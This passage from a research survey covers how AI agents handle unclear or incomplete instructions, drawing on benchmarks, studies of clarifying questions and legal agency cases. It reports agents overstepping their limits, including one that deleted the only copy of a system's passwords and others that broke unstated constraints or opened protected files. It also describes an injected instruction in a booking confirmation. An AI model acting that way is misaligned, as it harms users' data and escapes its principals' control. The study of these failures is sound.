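The models seem to have skipped the note because it sounded settled. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from it, they looked up its source about two-thirds of the time. Showing the date of the latest record hardly changed what they checked, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit an option under consideration worked very well. Allowing more lookups did too. In a later experiment, models with four lookups chose the source of the warning 89% of the time, compared with 17% for models with two.

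Suppose the agent's own notes from March include "no job reads the 2022 folder". The agent should check this again before deleting the folder, because the deletion depends on it. It needn't recheck a note about who created the folder.

### When checking is costly, risky or intrusive

A check, like a question, is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Li, Zhang and colleagues' system makes 30 language model calls each time it decides whether to act, ask or check. When limited to 16 such decisions per task, it completed 29.4% of tasks. With no limit, it completed 28.2% and took about a quarter longer. The difference in success may be due to chance, but the extra effort evidently didn't help the system complete more tasks.

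Some checks change the thing being checked. The agent could rename a folder overnight to see which job fails, but that would break the job. Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted their system's checks to read-only tools so that checking couldn't alter an order or a booking.

Even reading can do harm if the information is confidential. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of office agents, treats reading a protected file as an action that needs authorization. Its situations come in pairs that look identical until the agent consults the record showing whether it may proceed, so an agent that opens the protected file before checking that record will break the rules in one of each pair. For the exports, the agent can probably learn what it needs from folder names and file dates, without opening any customer's record.

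### Evidence that agents have and don't use

Looking is useful only if the agent draws the right conclusions from what it finds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, began with 100 real coding sessions. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the work turned out to need. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later. They counted any evidence available by the time the user added the requirement, including errors from the agent's own work, so a careful look at the start would have revealed fewer.

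The researchers then built TiGanEval, a benchmark in which the project always contains the answer. In their main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

There are 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all of them from code, past records or experiments. A language model plays the owner, who understands only part of the task. The opening instruction covers at most two of the requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. If the agent's work fails, the owner describes a visible consequence, such as a customer who paid twice, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four submissions.

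Liu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. In the *literal* condition, the agent had to treat the owner's words as the complete specification. In the *partial* condition, it received the same incomplete instruction, but its system prompt described the owner's messages as evidence and told it to investigate the project. In the *full* condition, the instruction stated all five requirements. The table shows the range across eight leading models on their first submission.

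| Condition | Share of requirements met | Tasks with all five met |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 26–50% | 0–19% |
| Partial | 42–69% | 3–28% |
| Full | 84–94% | 61–83% |

Each model's success rate was 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. This all-or-nothing measure somewhat exaggerates the loss, since most models still met about half or more of the requirements. Treating the instruction as evidence helped, because every model met more requirements in the partial condition than in the literal one. But the models failed to infer the remaining requirements, most of which they could meet when someone spelled them out.

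Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, including some by four smaller models. Only 5 failed mainly because the agent never made the decisive check. In 25 others, the agent made up its own rule and stuck to it, although the project documented a different one. In 21, it ran a test whose output showed the problem but never fixed it. In 11, it fixed the case the owner had reported but not the underlying fault, and in 10 it followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Most of the rest failed in more basic ways, such as repeating the same call.

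Models differed widely in the single-task case that the researchers describe in detail. An owner wanted a nightly check of server settings but had stated only one of the five requirements. Kimi-K3 worked out two more from the records and met three on its first submission. GPT-5.6-Luna met only the stated one at first, but used each of the owner's complaints to find the rule behind it and eventually met all five. GPT-5.6-Sol met two, fixed a symptom without finding its cause, and then twice resubmitted unchanged work.

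*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Researchers placed a file containing the solution where the agent could find it. The agent succeeded 56% of the time without a hint and 82% of the time when instructed to run the file. It could use the information but often didn't investigate it unprompted.

Liu and colleagues gave three models a read-only planning phase so that they could explore more before starting. This didn't raise the success rate of any of them, partly because the agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The problem was also worse in the research tasks. A missing software requirement often produces an error when the agent runs something, but a missing control in an experiment doesn't, so the agent has to notice it by reading.

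### When the principal doesn't know either

Asking the owner about the missing requirements wouldn't have helped much. Liu and colleagues instructed the simulated owner to answer only from the owner's own knowledge, and otherwise to say "I do not know" and send the agent back to the project. Real shop owners would probably do the same if an agent asked whether a timed-out payment had gone through.

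A principal can also be confident and wrong. In another task, the owner proposes splitting database text at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. If the agent asks whether to split at commas, the owner will repeat the mistake.

The agent can still ask about things the principal knows. The shop owner may not know what happens after a timeout, but certainly knows whether it is acceptable to charge a customer twice. The agent can ask which outcome the owner wants, if that is unclear, and work out from the logs how to achieve it.

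### When the records don't contain the answer

TiGanEval can't show that looking is usually enough, because its designers put every answer in the project. In Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, only the operator knows the facts that matter, so an agent can't find them by searching.

To build each task, the researchers wrote up the data of an optimisation problem as the agent's records, then added facts that only the operator knows, 235 in all. About half of these facts change a number in the records, and a quarter add a rule. The others take something out of use, such as a road, or change what the plan should optimise. The operator can send at most 15 messages, and the agent knows that only its first plan counts.

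Without those facts, most first plans were impossible to carry out, and the share reached 98% for the weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash. Tang and colleagues also score each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible or very poor). The models averaged 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask for the facts and 0.03 to 0.26 when they were given them. Every model therefore lost more from missing information than from difficulty in solving the problem. This was true even on the easiest tasks, where the agent only had to choose from six or seven listed plans. GPT-6.1 Sol scored a perfect 0 on these with all the facts and 0.18 without them.

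The models chose their questions poorly, as the earlier comparison with twin facts showed, but they did better after the operator rejected a plan. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its average score improved from 0.98 to 0.62 (lower is better) after the operator rejected its plans. A rejected plan does little harm in a benchmark, but correcting one after the vans have left is expensive.

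These tasks are hard partly because checking the records appears to work. In the vehicle-routing task, the outdated records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40 instead of 10:00. An agent that checks them gets a clear answer and has no obvious reason to ask about it. This limits methods that ask only when a lookup reveals a problem. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* considers a question after each tool call and asks it if the result exposes a gap. It raised success by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task, but an outdated record that looks complete exposes no gap.

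A better approach is to use the records to choose the questions. The agent can draft a plan, work out which recorded values would change it if they were wrong, and ask whether those values are still correct. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which the software that scores the plans also ranks possible questions. The agent would then ask about vehicle 1's deadline but not vehicle 2's.

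Neither benchmark shows how often real principals know facts that aren't in their records. The coding sessions are better evidence. In those sessions, the agent could have inferred about half of the later additions. A dispatcher's morning probably involves more unwritten facts than a coding session does.

### Inferring what is needed without exceeding the task

An agent that looks for unstated requirements might also find reasons to do things nobody asked for. This objection is serious because agents already overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests such as tidying a folder. In one run, the agent deleted a file that held the only copy of a system's passwords. In the paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it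 could touch, but it did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement. Agents evidently judge a task's limits less well when they have to infer them.

Overstepping may be less common in ordinary work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) had three models continue real coding sessions while another model played the user. About seven in ten of the 900 continuations received the lowest possible score for overeagerness. However, Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question about the code as an instruction to change it. Kimi K3 also gained the most in TiGanEval from treating instructions as evidence. We would expect this pattern if the objection were right, but one model isn't enough to establish a link.

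The best reply is to separate the requirements for the result from the actions the agent may take. In *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, information from the environment can fill in missing details of a task but cannot authorize new operations. An agent creating a calendar event can take the location from a booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the traveller's itinerary to an outside address, the agent should not follow it. Reading the logs in the payment example is safe by this standard, since it stops the agent from charging people again.

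The line is less clear in the nightly check of server settings. One of its unstated requirements is that deleting a reference configuration must also delete its records. An agent that infers this correctly writes code to delete data that the owner never mentioned, and TiGanEval counts this as a success. Liu and colleagues say that agents should revise a mistaken proposal only "within the authorized scope", but their scores measure whether the five requirements hold, so they can't show how often an agent exceeds that scope by acting on an inference.

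For the exports, suppose the retention policy requires a log of every deletion. The agent should keep one, because logging is part of doing the authorized job properly. Now suppose the policy also covers copies of the same records, and the agent finds some in a shared mailbox. Its access permissions may well allow it to delete them, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against inferring authority from the fact that an operation is available. The agent should tell the manager about the copies and leave the mailbox alone until the manager answers.

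## Words with more than one reading

Even after searching the shared drive carefully, the agent may not know which folders the manager meant by "the old customer exports". How it should respond depends on what is unclear about the phrase. The manager can settle some doubts with a short answer, but to settle others, the manager has to make a decision they haven't made yet.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

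A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. It is vague if it has one meaning without a sharp boundary.

Some ambiguity arises because a word has more than one sense. "Old" can mean aged, as in "an old building", or former, as in "my old address". An export is old in the first sense if staff made it long ago, and in the second if a newer one has replaced it, even as recently as yesterday.

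Ambiguity can also come from how words are grouped in a sentence, even when each word keeps the same meaning. "Old customer exports" could mean old exports of customer records or exports about former customers. "Before Friday's audit" could set a deadline for the deletion or describe exports made before the audit.

A phrase is ambiguous when it could refer to more than one thing. If the agent and the manager have been discussing two folders and the manager writes "delete the old one", the agent may understand every word and still not know which folder to delete. Ji and colleagues used this wording in some of the maintenance requests that led agents to act on the wrong object.

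A word can be vague even when its meaning is settled. Suppose "old" definitely means aged. A folder from 2015 is old and one from last week isn't, but there is no particular month in which a folder becomes old. The manager may never have had a cut-off in mind, so it is better for the agent to propose one, such as the start of last year, and let the manager change it than to ask which one the manager meant. If the drive holds only folders from 2015 and last week, the agent can ignore the vagueness.

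### What context settles

Most sentences have several possible readings, and people rarely notice. The philosopher Paul Grice explained much of this in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, that is, trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. Listeners then choose the reading that a cooperative speaker would most likely have meant.

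The agent can reason about the manager in the same way. If the manager calls these files "customer exports" every month, "old" almost certainly describes the exports, not the customers. The mention of an audit makes it somewhat more likely that "old" means past the retention period, though the audit may only be a deadline. A cooperative manager who writes "the old one" must think those words are enough to identify a folder, so the agent should look for one that would stand out to the manager, such as the folder they discussed an hour ago.

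A cooperative speaker can still be wrong about the situation. For example, a colleague may have added a second old folder this morning without telling the manager. If the agent finds two folders that fit equally well, the manager was probably wrong to think "the old one" would identify just one, and the agent has a good reason to ask.

### How people ask

People often ask each other for clarification. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) studied informal conversations between relatives and friends in 12 languages. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Many of these listeners had not heard properly, so people ask about meaning less often than that.

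In every language, listeners mostly used the same three kinds of question. They asked an open question ("Huh?"), asked about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or suggested an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to be as specific as they could. Under ordinary conditions, the estimated chance that a listener would choose an open question was 39%. It rose to 76–78% when there was noise, people talked over each other, or the listener was busy with something else. When an open question didn't solve the problem, the listener usually followed it with a more specific one.

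"Huh?" is the easiest question to ask, but the speaker then has to repeat everything. A listener who suggests an interpretation makes more effort, but the speaker often needs only to say "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that the question and its answer together were, on average, about as long as the original remark.

An agent that reads typed instructions hasn't misheard anything, so it seldom has a good reason to reply with the equivalent of "Huh?" It may also wait longer for an answer than someone would in a spoken conversation. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that people on the discussion site often start this kind of clarifying exchange but don't complete it. A manager is more likely than a stranger to reply, but even a manager will find it easier to answer a question that needs only one word.

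### Guess, cover every reading, or ask

If one reading is much more likely than the others, the agent can usually act on it, provided a mistake would be easy to notice and undo. When the manager asks only for a list of the old exports, the agent should produce the list and mention the cut-off it used.

Covering every reading works well for requests for information, as it did for the Santa question from CondAmbigQA. It also works for actions whose results can exist side by side. An agent that doesn't know whether "quarterly" means calendar or fiscal quarters could prepare both versions of a short report.

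When the readings lead to incompatible actions and a mistake would be serious, the agent should ask. If it can name the likely readings, it should offer them as a choice. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for an Adobe assistant that answers business users' questions about their data. If a user types only "ABC", an ordinary language model might ask, "What do you mean by ABC?" ECLAIR first runs several detectors, one of which searches the customer's database for objects with that name. It passes the results to a language model, which can then ask, "Do you mean the dataset or the segment?" The user answers by clicking a button.

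Naming the candidates usually works better because the user doesn't have to work out what confused the agent. It also makes more questions worth asking, because they take less time to answer. In the version of the two-folder example where deleting the right folder saved 10 minutes and deleting the wrong one wasted 3, the agent needed about 85% confidence to skip a question that took 2 minutes of staff time. If the manager can answer by clicking a button, and the whole interruption takes 20 seconds, the agent needs about 97% confidence to skip it.

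A list of possible readings may leave out the right one. A busy manager may then click the closest option, and the agent will wrongly treat the matter as settled. Adding "or something else?" to the list helps. When the agent can't think of plausible readings, it should ask a more open question but still name the part it doesn't understand, such as "What would you like to know about abc123?"

Murzaku and colleagues tested ECLAIR on 100 real queries that an existing detector had flagged as ambiguous. Human annotators decided which of them needed a clarifying question. When ECLAIR asked a question, one was needed 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a simpler system in which GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote the questions. But ECLAIR asked about only 64% of the queries that needed a question, while the simpler system asked about 83%. The team accepted this because it mainly wanted to avoid bothering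 users. That makes sense for an assistant that looks things up, since a user who gets the wrong answer can rephrase the query. An agent that deletes files should probably miss fewer necessary questions, even if that means asking more unnecessary ones.

The experiment didn't compare questions that list the possible meanings with open questions, so the case for listing them relies mainly on how people talk and on the time it saves. Murzaku and colleagues also found that some users typed only keywords, as they would into a search engine. These users often had a better experience when the assistant inferred what they wanted. Sometimes the assistant answered first and mentioned the other possible meaning at the end.

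### Comparing what each reading leads to

An agent has to notice the ambiguity before it can choose among these responses. One way is to write out several interpretations and compare what it would do under each. Researchers have tried related methods on questions. Zhang and Choi (2023) simulated several user-assistant conversations and measured how much the user's possible intentions varied. Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model generate several answers to one question, then checked the answers for signs of ambiguity.

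Suppose the manager writes in December 2026, and the drive holds one folder from each January and July since 2021. The agent can list the folders it would delete under each reading, without deleting anything:

| Reading of "old" | Folders to delete |
|---|---|
| Past the 24-month retention period | 8, from 2021 to 2024 |
| From before this year | 10, from 2021 to 2025 |
| Replaced by a newer export | 11, all except July 2026 |

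All three readings include the eight folders from 2021 to 2024, so the agent doesn't need to ask what "old" means. It can say that it plans to delete those eight and ask whether to delete the two from 2025 as well, or those two and January 2026. The manager may find a question about particular folders easier to answer than an abstract one.

Interpretations that sound different may lead to the same action, so the agent should compare the actions. Answers can also vary because the model lacks a fact, even when the question is clear. For example, a model that doesn't know when the company last changed its retention policy may give a different date each time. To find the cause, the agent can fix one interpretation and generate several answers. If the answers still vary, the agent lacks a fact, but if they vary only when the interpretation changes, the wording is ambiguous. Li, Zhang and colleagues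 make a similar distinction between doubt about the user's goal and doubt about the world.

The method also fails if the agent never thinks of the right reading. The manager might have meant exports about former customers, which is not one of the three readings in the table. In that case, deleting the eight folders on which those three agree could destroy the records of people who still buy from the company. Agreement among the agent's readings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the same model wrote them all. The agent can reduce this risk by deliberately varying the word senses, how the words are grouped and what they might refer to.

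### Models that detect ambiguity but don't ask

Language models can detect some ambiguity when told to look for it, but they seldom ask about it on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions. Human annotators had labelled 575 of these as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer is different for each film version.

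Each model did two tasks. In one, it judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, it responded to the question, and a second model recorded whether the response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tasks with and without relevant passages from Wikipedia. The table shows six of the models, and the first two columns of figures are for judgments made without the passages.

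| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, without passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
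| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Nine of the ten models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this, because human raters reward answers that look helpful.

The title may overstate how much the models "know". Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so almost as often as it called ambiguous questions ambiguous, so its judgments did little to distinguish the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them best, but it called ambiguous questions ambiguous only 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would often have asked unnecessarily.

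The asking rates may be low partly because Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly. The scoring would also count a response that listed three actresses who had played Annie as an answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well. Most of the models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the asking rates are so low that better scoring probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

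Passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But with passages, eight of the ten models asked about ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two didn't change. For most models the drop was only a few questions out of 575, so the two Claude models provide the clearest evidence. Passages also lowered GPT-4o's rate of detecting ambiguity from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie think models take a relevant passage as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether the question has other readings.

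An agent that searches before asking could still misread the request. Suppose a manager mentions "old exports" and the agent finds a folder named "exports_old". A colleague may have chosen that name years ago for some other purpose, so the agent should check that the folder fits the manager's goal as well as the wording of the request.

Models also identify some kinds of ambiguity more readily than others. They attributed ambiguity to several things sharing a name more often than people did, and to unclear scope much less often. For example, a question about fighting in the First World War has unclear scope if it could concern the whole war or one battle. If agents follow the same pattern, they may ask which "exports" folder the manager means but not whether the request covers every regional office.

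### Ambiguous orders in the law

Courts have long had to decide who bears the loss when a human agent misreads an unclear order. The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. A merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit. They shipped that, and he refused to accept it. The order could be read as requiring a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, or as letting the agents send what they could get. The Lords decided for the agents because they had honestly acted on a reasonable reading.

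Courts elsewhere adopted the rule, including one in Ceylon in *Majeed v. Weiss et al*. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia applied it to a document setting out agents' powers. The court added that a jury could treat the principals' failure to object within a reasonable time as agreement.

The rule protects only reasonable readings, and sometimes the reasonable thing to do is ask. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff thought that when an order's ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, "it may well be right" for an agent to have it clarified if there is time, especially with modern communications. The UK Supreme Court quoted him with approval in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). He did not say that an agent must ask about every ambiguity, but an agent who could easily have asked will find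 it harder to defend a guess.

The Supreme Court also discussed a 1920s case in which a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have noticed the possible mistake and asked him about it. The House of Lords decided for the bank on the facts, but didn't question the principle that a bank must take reasonable care with unclear instructions.

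American law has a similar test. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints the rule on interpretation from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. An agent that knows what the principal means by a phrase must use that meaning. Otherwise, it must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal. So an agent that knows the manager always uses "old" for exports past the retention period can't rely on a dictionary. The rule includes no explicit duty to ask, although a reasonable person would sometimes do so.

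In *Woodhouse AC Israel Cocoa Ltd SA v Nigerian Produce Marketing Co Ltd* (1972), the House of Lords decided that someone who relies on another party's statement can hold that party to it only if the statement is clear and unequivocal. The reader therefore bears the risk of unclear wording, whereas under *Ireland v. Livingston* the principal bears it as long as the agent's reading is reasonable. Lawyers sometimes cite *Woodhouse* in discussions of ambiguity, but it concerns a different problem and provides no basis for a duty on agents to seek clarification.

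These cases concern human agents and companies, so they are only a guide to how an AI agent should behave. The agents in Mauritius would have waited weeks for a reply, while an AI agent can send a question in seconds. By Lord Justice Goff's reasoning, an AI agent will seldom have a good excuse for guessing when an ambiguity is obvious and a mistake would be serious. But questions still take up the manager's time. The courts were also deciding who should pay for a mistake, rather than how to avoid one. An agent that deletes the wrong folder after a reasonable misreading may not be at fault, but the company still loses the folder.

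*Philipp* also shows where the legal duty to clarify ends. Criminals had tricked Fiona Philipp into telling her bank to send £700,000 abroad. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse, because her instructions were clear and it wasn't the bank's job to judge whether they were wise. Even if an AI agent should do more to protect its principal, it should make clear whether it is asking what an instruction means or warning that the instruction may be a mistake.

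## Goals that leave out what matters

Clarifying an instruction doesn't reveal requirements it leaves out. Suppose the manager says "Delete the old customer exports before Friday's audit" and explains that "old" means past the 24-month retention period. The instruction now has only one meaning, and the agent knows which eight folders to delete. The company could still fail the audit, because the auditors may want a deletion record that the instruction doesn't mention.

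### Deliverables, success conditions and constraints

A clear request can leave out the *deliverable*, which is what the agent should produce or bring about. If the manager writes only "The audit is on Friday and the old exports are on the shared drive," the agent can't tell whether to delete the folders, list them or move them. This gap is easy to notice because the agent has no final step to work towards.

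A request can also leave out a *success condition*, something the result must satisfy to be useful. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, describe a user who asks a phone assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The assistant could connect the AirPods, start the podcast and report that it had finished. But each listener would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's sound balance is set far to one side, so the assistant also needs to switch to mono and centre the balance. The listeners would probably notice the problem within seconds, whereas the manager might not learn about the missing deletion record until Friday.

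A missing *constraint* is harder to notice. Suppose the legal department has told staff to keep the 2022 folders because of a lawsuit, but the manager has forgotten. The agent deletes all eight folders, logs each deletion and reports success. The drive looks as the manager expected, and nobody discovers the mistake until a lawyer asks for the files.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since "the 2022 folders must still exist" could also be a success condition. The practical question is whether the agent or its principal would notice the omission by comparing the finished work with the request.

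Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, using a simulated iPhone. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but would want to keep active projects and files without backups. The agents couldn't ask questions, but they could discover every requirement by exploring the phone. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The researchers had discarded scenarios that every leading model passed, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, and newer models may do better. When agents met only some of the requirements, it was often because they had acted without first checking calendars, settings or connected devices.

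Danger alone doesn't seem to prompt agents to stop and ask. In maintenance tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. But they acted almost as often when the same operation was requested on a shared system, where a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs), as on a contained one (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent candidates to ask about, whereas danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

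### How each gap affects an agent's work

AM-Bench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, measures these effects on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has seven versions. One is fully specified, and in each of the six others, either the goal, the context (including inputs) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The "goal" label covers both deliverables and success conditions, so the results don't separate the two.

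In one task, the full request is for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version is for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version contains only the file's location and some limits on what the agent may use.

The researchers ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools, context and a way to reach the user. They ran each combination three times on every version of every task, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full version, including any it hadn't seen. A run was successful if it was both complete and compliant. The table also shows how many tokens, or small pieces of text, the models processed.

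| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Tokens per run | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% |
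| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 | 4.9% |

Goal gaps lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, though most of these runs broke no rules. Constraint gaps lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, so a manager who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the violations.

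Context gaps added about 66,600 tokens per run, an increase of 62%, probably because agents had to find and compare possible sources. Despite the extra searching, completion fell by 51.3 points.

Agents responded differently to vague goals than to missing ones. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. This agent used tools intended for some other goal in 72.8% of runs when the goal was vague, compared with 27.2% when it was missing. With no goal, it usually stopped before the final step. A vague goal evidently gives an agent something to guess at, which may be why agents asked about vague goals less than half as often as about missing ones. When the goal was missing, this agent left the task unfinished without breaking a rule in 112 runs, but it asked for information in only 55 of them.

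The constraint results probably overstate the effect of leaving out a limit. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The missing-constraint version drops this rule, but it also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful. An agent that opened those files was arguably following its instructions. When Qu and colleagues removed only the statement of what the agent was authorized to do, overstepping rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on the models they compared. That effect is much smaller, but still worrying for an agent that can delete files.

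An agent can also lose track of a limit that its principal did state. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), runs of the same task began with identical steps and diverged only after the limit had dropped out of the agent's context.

### What answers would recover

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the task. Runs without a question kept their own results. The estimated success of a run is therefore

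(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

where *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the share of the three matching full-information runs that succeeded. If an agent with no goal asks what to produce and then stops, and it succeeded in two of its three runs with full instructions, its failed run counts as two-thirds of a success.

By this method, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The main reason for the difference is that agents asked a question in only 4.9% of the missing-constraint runs. When they did ask, the estimated gain averaged about 65 percentage points, compared with 75 for missing goals. If agents had asked in every run, the same method would have put success at 76.5% in all six versions, because every run would have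 received a full-information result.

The method generously assumes that one question recovers everything missing from the request, and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. It also ignores the time spent on the exchange and any rules the agent broke before asking. These assumptions are especially doubtful for constraints. If the agent asks where to save a list of meeting times, the method assumes it also learns which profiles it mustn't open, but a real principal would probably just name a folder.

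How often an agent asked also depended on its harness. Across the six underspecified versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 8.5–10.7% with the other three. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate was 47.3% with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues saw a similar difference with Codex-5.1-mini, whose rate was 31.8% in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. They suspect that agents ask more often when they have an explicit tool for asking the user.

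Success with full instructions also did not predict success without them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models on fully specified tasks, but they came fourth and fifth out of five on average across the other versions.

### Noticing a gap, asking and using the answer

A question helps only if the agent notices that something is missing, asks for it in a useful way, and acts on the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these three steps separately. The researchers had GPT-4o write vaguer summaries of 500 software problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe agents of that time.

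To test whether agents noticed gaps, the researchers gave them either the full report or the summary and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. An agent should ask questions when it gets the summary but not when it gets the full report. An agent that always asks or never asks is right half the time.

Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time when the prompt described questions as critical to success. When the prompt merely allowed questions, the model asked none for 44% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With the strongest encouragement, DeepSeek-v2 asked less often than when the prompt was neutral. Under the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 94% of the summaries but also for 93% of the full reports, so a prompt can make an agent ask more without making it better at telling when a question is necessary.

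For the other two steps, the researchers required agents to ask questions. They measured how much agents learned by comparing numerical representations of the text before and after the conversation. This measure treats all new information as equally useful. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder but asked an average of 4.0 questions, compared with Qwen's 6.0. Claude read the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there. Llama asked broad questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and learned the least. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the user didn't know.

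With answers from the user, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their success rates with full reports. DeepSeek reached 59% of its full-report rate and Llama 54%. The two Claude models got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute such differences to how well models use the information they get. Sonnet's better coding is a simpler explanation for the gap between these two, because both recovered about the same share of their own full-report performance.

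The evidence of wasted answers is better for Qwen 3 Coder, which sometimes asked the user which files to change and then searched the code for them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 also gained less from answers than expected. With answers, it solved 41.8% of the problems, barely more than Sonnet 3.5, although it was much stronger than Sonnet 3.5 when both had full reports. Its score with answers was only 61% of its score with full reports.

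These summaries mostly left out code snippets and error messages, which an experienced programmer would notice were missing. An agent that detects such gaps may still miss an unstated limit. *SWE-Clar* (2026) continues this approach with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses 100 tasks and scores the models' clarification separately from their finished software.

### Information that matters and that people can supply

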